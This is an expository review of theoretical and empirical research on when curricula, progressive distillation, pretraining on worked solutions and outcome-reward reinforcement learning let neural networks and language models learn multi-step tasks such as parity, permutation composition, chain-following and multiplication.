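The proof builds in much of the solution. It fixes the matrices that copy information between layers and connects each length of example to the layer meant to learn it. These choices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but they do specify the plan of repeated doubling. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer, without this design, on 4-fold composition. It learned the task from 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when all the examples had length 4.

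### Parity on mostly empty inputs

Parity has no obvious shorter version, because labelling the parity of a few hidden bits requires knowing which bits are hidden. But choosing different inputs can still make the task easier. If an input contains a single 1, its label shows whether the position of that 1 belongs to the hidden set. For example, the label for 00001000 is 1 exactly when position 5 is in the set.

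Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, used inputs in which most bits are 0. Write the bits as +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, as in the gradient argument, and let μ be the average value of each bit. On ordinary random inputs μ is 0, and no single bit is correlated with the parity. With biased inputs, the covariance between bit i and a parity of k bits is

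- μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) if bit i is in the hidden set
- 0 if it is not

The first value follows because multiplying the parity by one of its own bits leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, so the product has average μ^(k−1). The separate averages of the parity and the bit multiply to μ^(k+1). For a bit outside the set, the average of the product and the product of the averages are both μ^(k+1).

The bias has to be strong. For 20 hidden bits, the covariance is about 0.0000014 when μ is 0.5, but 0.037 when μ is 0.95, which is close to its maximum. At that bias, a 100-bit input contains 2.5 ones on average, and a few thousand examples are enough to distinguish the hidden positions from the others.

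A standard network that finds the hidden set on such inputs does not learn to compute the parity on ordinary ones, where about half the bits are ones, because its training data contained practically no inputs of that kind. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train in two stages, first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. They proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn any parity over an even number of bits this way in polynomial time. Their bound is on the order of d³k⁸ computations, up to logarithmic factors, for a loss function chosen to simplify the proof, and about d¹⁹ for the more common hinge loss.

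In one experiment, a network with 100 hidden units learned the parity of 20 hidden bits out of 100 within 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and fell quickly once the second stage began. The same network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs of training on uniform inputs alone.

This comparison gives the two learners different data, and it requires someone who can label inputs of any chosen bias. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies whether the order of the examples alone can help. Both learners use the same dataset, in which a small fraction ρ of the inputs are sparse (they have few ones) and the rest are uniform. One learner receives the inputs in random order. The other trains on the sparse inputs first. It can identify them by counting ones, so it needs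 no knowledge of the hidden set.

When ρ is below about 1/d⁴ and the number of hidden bits is fixed, the curriculum needs about d training steps, while random order needs at least about d². In a random batch, the sparse examples contribute only a fraction ρ of the average gradient, so their signal disappears in the noise. Sorting the data groups the sparse examples together, which keeps their signal from being diluted.

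The gain is a power of d, far smaller than the exponential gains from step labels, and the theorem holds only under extreme conditions. For 100 bits, it requires that fewer than one example in 100 million be sparse, and its lower bound applies only to batches of roughly 10¹⁶ examples or more. The lower bound also covers only gradient descent with added random noise.

The order matters here because the easy examples are rare. In Theorem 4 on composition, every length has an equal share of the loss, and random order works.

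### Learning from a half-trained teacher

Progressive distillation also provides an intermediate signal, and it doesn't need easier inputs. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network instead of the true labels. The teacher has usually finished training, but in progressive distillation the student learns from a series of snapshots saved while the teacher was still learning.

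Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this on a parity of 6 hidden bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for almost 10 million steps and then rose sharply. The student trained on one early snapshot for a million steps before switching to the finished teacher:

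| Snapshot | Stage of the teacher's improvement | Did the student learn the parity? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million steps | beginning | no |
| 10.2 million steps | middle | yes, with 100% accuracy |
| 10.8 million steps | end | no |

Midway through the teacher's improvement, its predictions correlated strongly with the individual hidden bits. The true parity has no such correlation, so the correlation must have come from the teacher's mistakes, which depended on the bits it was beginning to use. The correlation faded as the teacher became more accurate. A finished teacher gives the same answers as the labels, so its predictions provide no more information about individual bits than the labels do.

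A network of width about 2ᵏ needs at least on the order of d^(k−1) examples to learn from labels or from a finished teacher. Ignoring constants, that is about 10¹⁰ examples in this experiment. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that an intermediate teacher avoids this bound, because its correlation with each hidden bit is at least of order 1/k.

The reduction applies only to the student. The teacher had to find the hidden bits from the labels alone, which is feasible for 6 bits but not for 50. Progressive distillation can pass on what a network has already found, but it does not make an intractable search tractable. In the same paper, students also learned faster with intermediate teachers on artificial grammars and on ordinary text, where the teacher gradually learned patterns that span more words.

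### Why shorter problems help a pretrained model

Unlike these networks, a pretrained language model already has some chance of solving a problem. Suppose a solution requires ten choices in a row, each among eight options. A model that chooses at random finds the whole solution about once in a billion attempts. If it has already learned to make the first nine choices correctly, it succeeds about once in eight attempts.

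Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*. They treat reasoning as a path through a tree. At each of k steps, the model chooses one of about d earlier values and combines it with its current result. Training with outcome reward on full problems takes at least on the order of d^(2k+2) samples, while a curriculum takes at most about (k + 1)d², up to logarithmic factors.

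The theorem covers two curricula. One starts with short chains and lengthens them, rewarding the model when the shortened chain ends in the right value. The other gives the model most of a correct chain to complete and gradually provides less of it. In both cases the supervisor needs the intermediate results. For parity, rewarding shortened chains means checking the running parity after one hidden bit, then two, then three. The proof therefore shows that outcome rewards are enough when the result of every step also serves as an outcome. This is weaker than showing that final answers can replace step labels.

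In a test with 3 hidden bits out of 8, both curricula succeeded with 76 samples, while direct training needed 1,600,076. The task is easier than that ratio suggests, since there are only 56 possible hidden sets. The theorem also allows direct training only one large update, while the curricula get one per stage.

The gains were much smaller in an actual language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Bu and colleagues let the model make between 1 and 256 attempts at each problem and measured how often at least one was right. Averaged over these numbers of attempts and three sets of problems, the success rate was 26.9% without a curriculum, 29.0% with lengthening chains and 28.5% with shrinking hints. On mathematics problems, shrinking hints did worse than no curriculum.

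### Does the order matter for language models?

Easy examples can be essential even when the supervisor provides no intermediate results. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on Blocksworld, where it has to plan a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks. A problem's difficulty is the number of moves it requires. These are the percentages of test problems solved after reinforcement learning on random mixtures of the listed lengths:

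| Plan lengths in training | 1 move | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0 | 55.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 98 | 100 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 2.6 |

The model learned six-move plans only when the training data included plans of every shorter length. It could solve a few one-move problems from the start, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward.

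Easy examples were less important for Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The original model solved 0.1% of the five-number problems. Training on only five-number problems raised its success rate to 18.1%, the same as training on a mixture of all lengths.

The evidence that a particular order helps is weaker. Parashar and colleagues designed schedules that shift the mixture gradually toward harder problems. On Countdown, their best schedule solved 41% of the five-number problems, compared with 31.5% for strict easy-to-hard order. On six-move Blocksworld problems, strict order solved 5.8%, and three versions of the same gradual schedule solved 32.9%, 10.5% and 2.0%. The paper reports both 21.1% and 26.3% for what appears to be the same random mixture, so the best schedule's 6.6-point lead over the higher figure could be partly chance.

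The paper also describes its schedules as more sample-efficient, which holds only for hard problems. Every Blocksworld run used 12,800 training samples:

| Training method | Samples of six-move problems | Total samples | Six-move problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 12,800 | 12,800 | 0% |
| Random mixture | 3,200 | 12,800 | 21.1% or 26.3% |
| Gradual schedule (the version counted) | 3,580 | 12,800 | 10.5% |

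Training on the random mixture used fewer hard samples than training on the gradual schedule, and the resulting model solved more of the hard problems. Including easier problems reduces the number of hard samples needed, whatever order the problems come in.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested the order of training examples more directly. They used artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, such as word problems with a given number of inference steps. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on easier problems and tested them on harder ones, comparing schedules including random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed, each with the same number of updates. No schedule was consistently better, either in reinforcement learning or when the models imitated worked solutions.

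These are some of the results for reinforcement learning on the hardest arithmetic problems. In one type, the model needs a chain of 11 to 18 inference steps after training on at most 5. In the other, it combines 16 to 19 stated quantities after training on at most 10:

| Model and problem type | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, inference steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
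| Llama 3.2 3B, inference steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, inference steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, stated quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |

Mordig and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the practical value of curricula. The evidence supports them on the order of examples, but the random baseline also contained problems of every training difficulty, so the experiment did not test whether a model needs the easy ones.

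The starting models were also much stronger than the one used on Blocksworld. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, already solved 95% of the one-step problems and 39% of the five-step problems, the longest in its training data. It could earn rewards at every level from the first update, so it had little need for a gradual start. The results agree with Theorem 4, in which a balanced mixture works as well as a schedule. However, the authors caution that larger models or other training budgets might behave differently.

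### What the easier examples must share

The composition and parity curricula both work because the easy examples involve the same hidden components as the hard ones. In the composition task, the 1-fold examples between them start at every pair. If they all started at the first pair, they would reveal π₁ but none of the other hidden permutations. In the parity task, the sparse and uniform inputs have the same hidden set.

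Cornacchia and Mossel constructed a task where this connection fails. The label is the parity of one hidden set of bits if the share of +1 bits is below some threshold, and of a completely different set if it is above. If the easy stage contains only inputs below the threshold, while most uniform inputs are above it, the learner finds the first set, which doesn't help on most uniform inputs. Any curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails in this way for some threshold. The proof covers noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks, when the size of the second hidden set grows with the input length d but more slowly than √d. They conjecture that shifting the bias continuously would solve the problem, since the learner would then see inputs on both sides of every threshold.

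Whether easier examples share steps with the hard problem therefore depends on the task as well as on the examples chosen, and checking this takes some knowledge of how the hard problem works. For some tasks, no choice or ordering of inputs is enough. A pseudorandom function, for example, remains unpredictable even to an efficient learner that can pick its own inputs. A curriculum for such a function would have to include the outputs of simpler functions, such as the first gates in its circuit, and those outputs are step labels.

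## When can reward for correct answers teach the steps?

With outcome reward, nobody supplies the intermediate results, so the model has to find them by trial and error. It writes many chains, some reach the right answer, and policy gradient makes those chains more likely. If chains with a particular step succeed more often than chains without it, training reinforces the step even though nobody has judged it.

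### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, expressed this condition as a single number. Their model already knows J simple operations, such as copying a bit or multiplying two values, and has to choose one of them at each of S steps. A verifier then accepts or rejects the finished chain as a whole, without judging its individual steps. For each operation at each step, the task-advantage ratio is

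ρ = (chance of a correct answer if the model chooses the operation) / (chance of a correct answer if it does not)

Training uses only the chains that succeed. Let q be the probability that the model chooses the operation at this step, and q⁺ the operation's share among the successful chains. Theorem 5.2 gives the average change in the operation's score, which determines how likely the model is to choose it next time:

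ηγ² × q⁺ × (1 − q) × (1 − 1/ρ)

Here η is the learning rate and γ is a constant of the model. The last factor sets the direction of the update, so the score rises if ρ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Suppose the model chooses an operation 10% of the time. Chains with it succeed 30% of the time and other chains 20%, so ρ is 1.5. The operation then appears in 14.3% of the successful chains. The three factors after ηγ² multiply to 0.043, which is the operation's 14.3% share of successful chains minus its 10% share of all chains. The score rises in proportion to this difference.

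Theorem 5.4 states when these updates lead to the right chain. At every step, the right operation must have a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive α, and every wrong operation a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for any model that is at least as likely to choose each right operation. The success rate then reaches 1 − ε, with high probability, after a number of updates on the order of

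(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²

where m is the smaller of ε and the lowest initial probability of any right operation. Doubling the length of the chain therefore roughly quadruples the number of updates. The batches in the proof also grow roughly as S², so the total number of successful chains grows roughly as S⁴, which is still polynomial.

### Why parity fails

For parity, Barzilai and colleagues have the model go through the d input bits in order and either multiply each one into a running parity or ignore it. One wrong choice produces the parity of a different set from the hidden one, so the final answer is correct exactly half of the time, as it would be for any other wrong set.

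The ratio is easy to calculate for any task with this property. Suppose there are J operations at each of S steps, the model chooses among them at random, and every wrong chain gives the right answer half of the time. If the model makes the right choice at one step, its other S − 1 choices are all right with probability J^−(S−1). The chance of a correct answer is then ½(1 + J^−(S−1)), compared with ½ after a wrong choice, so

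ρ = 1 + J^−(S−1)

For ten operations and ten steps, the ratio is 1.000000001, so a correct step raises the success rate from 50% to 50.00000005%. Detecting such a small difference by averaging takes on the order of 10¹⁸ chains. For parity over 30 input bits, with two options per bit, the ratio exceeds 1 by about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹.

The right steps have an advantage, so Theorem 5.4 applies, but it requires exponentially many updates in d. Lyu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about outcome reward using the variance bound on gradients.

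The calculation also shows how much depends on the starting model. If the model makes the right choice with probability q at each of the other steps, the ratio becomes 1 + q^(S−1). For ten steps:

| Chance of the right choice at each other step | Task-advantage ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.000000001 |
| 50% | 1.002 |
| 80% | 1.13 |
| 90% | 1.39 |

Outcome reward could therefore finish teaching parity to a model that already gets most steps right, but it can't teach a model that starts out choosing at random.

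### When partly correct chains help

Barzilai and colleagues also analysed a case in which every right step helps, whether or not the others are right. Each wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by some λ between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance of recovering from the mistake. The ratio for a right choice is then 1/λ. If each mistake halves the chance of success, the ratio is 2, however long the chain is.

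They argue that this is closer to how language models reason, because a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely without ruling it out. This is plausible, but they leave measuring the ratio in a language model as an open problem.

Even with a good ratio, training can take a huge number of attempts. The theorem counts only updates on successful chains, and the training procedure keeps sampling until it has enough successes. Suppose the model makes the right choice 10% of the time and each mistake halves the chance of success. Each step then multiplies the success rate by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A chain of 10 steps succeeds about once in 400 attempts, and a chain of 100 steps about once in 10²⁶. The number of attempts per update therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the number of updates grows only as S².

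Outcome reward can fail to provide a usable signal in two ways. In parity, half of the random chains succeed, but success provides almost no information about the steps. In a long chain of the second kind, success would be informative, but the model almost never succeeds.

### Settling on a wrong chain

If the ratio for the right step is below 1, training moves the model away from the right chain, which is worse than having a ratio close to 1. Barzilai and colleagues constructed a small example. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model adds two more digits, each also 1 or 2. The verifier always accepts the continuation 1, 1, but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1. A model that always writes 1, 1 is therefore always right, and one that always writes 2, 2 is right half the time.

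Let p be the initial probability of writing 1 at each step. After a first 1, the model succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. After a first 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the second digit must be 2 and the prompt must have been 1. The ratio for writing 1 is

ρ = 2p / (1 − p)

which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. At p = 0.4 the ratio is 1.33, and training leads to perfect accuracy. At p = 0.3 it is 0.86, and the model ends up writing 2, 2 and stays at 50%. The proof covers every learning rate and assumes unlimited batches, so more data would not help. The model could also express the right solution from the start. It fails only because, with a poor partner for the second step, the right first step loses more often than the wrong one.

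The same two problems, rare rewards and a second-best solution that a learner can get stuck on, occur outside language models. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that chooses a number and must come close to a target. If the reward depends on the distance everywhere, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. If the reward is near zero except close to the target, the time grows exponentially with the square of that distance. In the simplest version of the model, starting six target widths away instead of three makes learning take about 1.2 times as long with the first kind of reward and about 100,000 times as long with the second.

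When large numbers also require effort from the learner, it can settle on values near zero instead of reaching the target, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting. In their model, a curriculum helps only slightly if informative rewards are frequent, but if they are rare, the learner may not learn at all without one.

### Easy examples in a graph task

Easier problems can make success frequent enough for a model to learn the steps without step labels. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* for a task in which the input lists the directed edges of two separate chains with n vertices each and names a starting vertex. The model has to find the end of the chain containing that vertex. Suppose the chains are 3→7→2→5 and 8→1→6→4, and the start is 7. The model writes one vertex after another until it writes 5 or 4. It gets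 a reward of 1 for ending at 5 and 0 for ending at 4, whatever it wrote in between.

Under a standard assumption about circuits, no transformer of fixed depth can always give the answer immediately for long chains. A single-layer transformer can find it by following the edges one at a time. But the reward does not favour this short route, because a model that mostly steps backward, sometimes steps forward and almost never leaves its chain also reaches the right end eventually.

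The outcome of training depends on how far the starting vertices are from the end:

- Theorem 2 covers training data in which a fixed share c of the examples start within a constant number of steps of the end. After a training time on the order of n²/(cε²), every step that the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for all starting vertices, including those at distances that never occurred in training.
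- Theorem 3 covers training data in which every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The model's behaviour then stays almost exactly as it was at the beginning, until the training time is exponential in n.

Training stalls for a reason similar to the problem with parity. Once the model jumps to a vertex that is not a neighbour, the symmetry of the two chains makes both ends equally likely, so only attempts without a jump provide information. Suppose, to simplify, that the model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise jumps. From two steps away, 64% of its attempts contain no jump, and it finds the right end 82% of the time. From 50 steps away, only about one attempt in 70,000 contains no jump, and its success rate is 50.0007%. Making forward steps slightly more likely therefore raises the reward noticeably from two steps away, but hardly at all from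 50.

The model applies the same rule at every vertex, so once it has learned to step forward from nearby vertices, it does so everywhere. The easy examples have to reward the same kind of step that the hard ones require, but they do not have to show the hard ones' intermediate steps.

### What the proof assumes

Both theorems rely on a strongly simplified model and training procedure:

- At the start, the model is more likely to step forward than backward, by a margin that does not shrink as n grows.
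- It also has a fixed chance of switching to the other chain. Otherwise it would already end in the right place, since a model that never leaves its chain has only one end to reach.
- The transformer has a single layer with a linear form of attention. Training changes only the attention weights, and the remaining weights already encode which vertices each edge connects.
- The model starts without a preference for particular vertices. It can write only vertices, and it can't write the same one twice in a row.
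- Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps.

Theorem 2 also excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, which Ran-Milo and colleagues consider an artefact of the proof.

The initial preference for forward steps matters most, because it is a small amount of the skill that training is supposed to teach. The paper describes it as weak, but for large graphs it is a substantial head start. With 1,000 vertices in each chain, a random guess would hit the next vertex about once in 2,000 attempts, whereas the theorem requires a success rate that stays above a constant. The paper motivates the assumption by noting that reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model.

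Their experiments suggest that short chains do not require it. They trained both sets of weights by ordinary policy gradient, starting from random values so close to zero that the model had almost no bias toward any direction. Trained on starting vertices at all distances from the end, the model solved 99.3% of test examples with 12-vertex chains and followed the edges directly in 94.2% of them. When trained only on examples at most four steps from the end, it solved every test example, including those 11 steps away.

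### Easy problems and language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the role of easy problems in pretrained language models. The problems were systems of equations with 15 variables, each with the value 0 or 1, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In a small example, x₁ = 1, x₂ = x₁ + 1 and x₃ = x₁ + x₂, so x₂ is 0 and x₃ is 1. The equations appear in random order, and the complexity of a problem is the number of variables on the longest path of dependencies to the target. The reward depended on the final answer and on keeping to the output format. All models took the same test, which contained only problems of complexity 15:

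| Problems used in reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Mixed, up to complexity 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Mixed, up to complexity 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

On the hard test, models trained only on hard problems did hardly better than guessing, which is right about half the time because the answer is always 0 or 1. Models trained only on problems of complexity 10 or lower did far better.

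Qwen2.5-3B reached 96.8% accuracy when trained on complexities 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% when trained on 13, 14 and 15. Both sets had three levels, so greater variety in the training data does not explain the difference. Models trained on only very simple problems also could not solve the hard ones.

In a separate run, the researchers started from a model with 100 million parameters that had seen only artificial arithmetic problems. Its pretraining data contained worked solutions with two to ten operations. After reinforcement learning, they tested it on problems with 20 operations and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was right:

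| Operations per problem in reinforcement learning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 20 | 43.15% |
| 10 to 20 | 84.77% |
| 10 to 17 | 78.68% |

This lenient measure shows whether the model can find the answer at all, not how often it does. The paper describes training without simple examples as failing entirely, which fits the equation problems but is too strong for this run. The easiest problems in these mixtures had ten operations, as many as the hardest in pretraining. A "simple" problem is therefore one that the model being trained can already solve some of the time.

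### The critical horizon

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how hard a problem can be before outcome reward stops working. The limit is for a task that resembles tracking rotations. The input gives a starting state, one of d possible, and a list of L operations, where L is the problem's horizon. The model writes the state after each operation and gets a reward only if the last state is right.

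The model is a one-layer transformer that can already apply any single operation to any state. It has to learn to attend to the operation in the list that belongs to the current step. At first it spreads its attention evenly over the whole list, so each operation gets less attention when the list is longer.

The strength of the pretrained skill sets the limit. Huang and colleagues describe this strength by a constant C. With even attention, the model gives the result of each listed operation a weight of about d^(C/L), compared with 1 for an unrelated state. Take 1,000 states and C = 8 as an illustration:

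- For a list of 4 operations, the weight is a million. Practically every step applies one of the four operations, so the model chooses all four correctly about once in 256 attempts. A lucky guess at the final state has a chance of only about one in 1,000, so most of the successful chains contain the right steps.
- For a list of 32 operations, the weight is 5.6, and there are 968 unrelated states. The right operation has a chance of about 0.5% at each step, and the model finds the whole chain about once in 10⁷⁴ attempts. It still gets a reward once in about 1,000 attempts, but only by luck.

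Policy gradient provably learns the task in polynomial time if the length L is at most C. If L is more than 2C, the gradient near the starting point is exponentially small in L. The theorems do not cover lengths between C and 2C.

A formula for the gradient shows where the barrier comes from. Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. The gradient that improves the model's attention is then roughly proportional to

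Δᴸ × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is small if the model rarely gets through the whole chain, and the second is small if it has little left to learn:

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

Supervised steps avoid the barrier by removing the factor Δᴸ. Under teacher forcing, the model can learn from step 40 even if it would have made a mistake at step 3. Huang and colleagues proved that the same transformer then learns, in polynomial time, lists far longer than C, with lengths up to a fixed power of log d. Its attention ends up concentrated on the right operation, as it does after successful reinforcement learning on short lists.

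The proof assumes that applying the listed operations in the wrong order, or repeating some, almost never produces the right final state, a property that parity lacks. Success on a short list is therefore strong evidence that the steps were right, and the only problem with long lists is that real successes are rare.

### How short problems make longer ones learnable

The table also suggests how training can get past the critical horizon without step labels. A model that has learned to find the right operation in short lists has a larger Δ on longer lists too. If the data contain lists of several lengths, training on the short ones can raise Δ until the next length provides a signal. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the order comes from training rather than a schedule. Wang and colleagues' theorem about composed permutations describes the same effect for training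 on labelled answers.

The effect depends on the gaps between lengths. In their theorems, the shortest lists have length C, each further length is R times the one before, and all lengths are equally common. Between mastering one length (99% success) and making visible progress on the next (1% success), there may be a plateau. Leaving aside a factor that is the same in all cases, its length is

- at most about d^(C − 1 − C²/(C+R)) if R is a constant
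- about d^(C−1) if R grows with d

With C = 8, doubling the length each time gives a plateau of at most about d^0.6, an eightfold increase gives at most about d³, and very large gaps give about d⁷. When the lengths are close together, the longer lists begin to contribute while the shorter ones still produce a useful gradient. With lengths far apart, the model has almost perfected the shorter lists before the longer ones contribute anything, and by then 1 − Δ is so small for the shorter lists that learning is very slow. The reward for a new length stays flat for a long time, then jumps because the model masters that length quickly once it makes visible progress.

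In a small experiment with 96 states, a model trained only on lists of 5 operations learned them almost perfectly, while models trained only on 15 or only on 45 operations made hardly any progress. A model trained on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 learned one length after another. With a mixture of 5 and 35, the success rate on the longer lists stayed near zero throughout, even though 35 is less than 45. The operations in this experiment give the same result in any order, and the theorem excludes such operations. Huang and colleagues think this difference has little effect at these lengths.

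They found the same pattern when language models learned to multiply. Unlike the networks that failed to learn multiplication from answers alone, these models could write out their own steps. They received a reward only for an exactly correct product. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with more than 90% accuracy within 100 updates, but when it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. The limit depends on the model. The larger Qwen3-4B learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, with a separate training run for each length.

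The researchers then mixed numbers of different lengths in the data. When the data included every length from three to nine digits, the smaller model learned one length after another and eventually solved some nine-digit problems. When it included only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled between lengths, and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero. For Qwen3-4B, they compared a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits with one of 4, 10 and 18 digits and found a similar result. That comparison is less clear because the second mixture has much longer numbers as well as larger gaps.

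In the theory, hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also require rarer skills, unfamiliar content, or planning and search. A smooth range of lengths would not help a model that lacks one of the operations.

### Creating easy problems from worked solutions

If the available problems are all too hard, a supervisor can make them easier by revealing part of the solution, as in the shrinking hints that Bu and colleagues studied. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* introduces AdaBack, a method that sets the hint size separately for each training problem. AdaBack reveals less of the solution the next time if the model's average reward on the problem reaches a threshold, and more if it doesn't.

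The test task was a chain of 16 small parities. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its choice and then the parity of three bits: the input bit, the bit it chose and the previous parity. It gets the full reward only if all 16 parities are right, which happens by chance once in 65,536 attempts. It gets a reward of 0.1 for output in the right format. After supervised training on 1,024 worked examples, the model's reward stayed at 0.1 during ordinary reinforcement learning, so it had learned only the format. With AdaBack, the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method that revealed solutions without adapting to the model reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

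AdaBack combines outcome reward with step labels, which come from solutions written in advance. It helps the model learn more from a set of worked examples that is too small for imitation alone. AdaBack also improved results on several sets of mathematics problems when training began from base models. It did not help models that had already been instruction-tuned, or whose pretraining had covered most of the problem types.

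## What does pretraining supply to models trained on outcomes?

The impossibility results for outcome reward apply to models that start with little skill at the individual steps. Language models start from pretraining on text that includes worked solutions as well as bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, showed that even a small share of worked solutions in the pretraining data can be enough for reinforcement learning to succeed on parity.

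### A mixture of chains and bare answers

The task is to compute the parity of all d input bits, written as +1 and −1. A fraction p of the training examples are long and contain every running product, x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. The rest are short and give only the final product. For the input −1, +1, −1, +1, a long example continues with −1, −1, +1, +1 and a stop symbol, and a short one continues with +1 and a stop symbol.

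As in the earlier parity experiments, a transformer learns quickly from the examples with steps but not from the bare answers. During pretraining it also learns how common each format is. When it samples from its predictions, it writes a correct chain with probability p and a bare guess with probability 1 − p. Half of the guesses are right, so its accuracy is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2

For p = 0.25, that is 62.5%. The transformers in the experiments matched this formula at every value of p.

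Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, gives a different result. Suppose p is 0.25 and the model samples 800 responses, of which 200 are chains and 600 are guesses. All the chains begin with x₁, and 300 of the guesses equal x₁ by chance. The most likely first token is therefore x₁, which begins 500 of the 800 responses. Of those 500, 300 stop after x₁ and 200 continue, so greedy decoding stops too. The model's answer is the first input bit, which matches the parity half of the time.

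In general, the probabilities after a first token equal to x₁ are

- stop: ((1 − p)/2) / ((1 + p)/2) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)
- continue: p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

Stopping is more likely when 1 − p is larger than 2p, or when p is below one third. Above one third, greedy decoding writes the whole chain and is always right. With 25-bit inputs, transformers switched from chance to perfect accuracy at about this value.

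### How reward makes the chains more common

Of the 800 sampled responses, all 200 chains and 300 of the guesses are correct. If the model now trains on only these 500 correct responses, chains make up 40% of its data instead of 25%. Because 40% is above one third, one round is enough for greedy decoding to succeed.

Each round doubles the ratio of chains to guesses, because all the chains pass the check and only half of the guesses do. Even very rare chains therefore become common quickly:

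| Share of chains in the pretraining data | Rounds until the share exceeds one third |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 9 |
| one in a million | 19 |

This avoids the usual difficulty with parity, where one correct step hardly changes the chance of a correct answer. Here the model already gets every step right once it starts a chain, so it only has to learn to start one. Starting a chain raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%, a task-advantage ratio of 2 for any number of bits.

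Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a series of linear predictors trained with STaR, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own rewarded outputs. Training takes on the order of log((1 − p)/p) rounds, each with a number of updates polynomial in d and 1/p. The share of chains can therefore be as small as any fixed power of 1/d, but not exponentially small.

The theorem's reward checks the whole chain, not just its last value, so it isn't strictly an outcome reward. This matters little when nearly all the model's chains are correct. A more restrictive assumption is that the predictor for the first token is linear in the input bits. Such a predictor can't express parity, so short answers would fail however the model was trained.

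The experiments did not need either assumption. On 50-bit inputs with p = 0.25, a four-layer transformer still had 50% accuracy under greedy decoding after training on 12.8 million examples. Tsilivis and colleagues then trained a checkpoint from the same kind of run with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same input, and rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose to 100% with a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in pretraining, and the responses grew from 1 token to 50.

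When the switch from pretraining to training on outcomes came too early, the model's responses grew longer but it did not always learn the parity, presumably because its reasoning steps were not yet reliable.

### Multiplication and mathematics problems

Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiplication, where a short guess is almost never right. They trained transformers from scratch on products of two numbers with four, five or seven digits. With few worked examples in the data, greedy accuracy stayed near zero, while sampled accuracy in some runs jumped to about p. Reinforcement learning then raised greedy accuracy to about 100% in most settings, so testing only greedy decoding would have made the skill look new.

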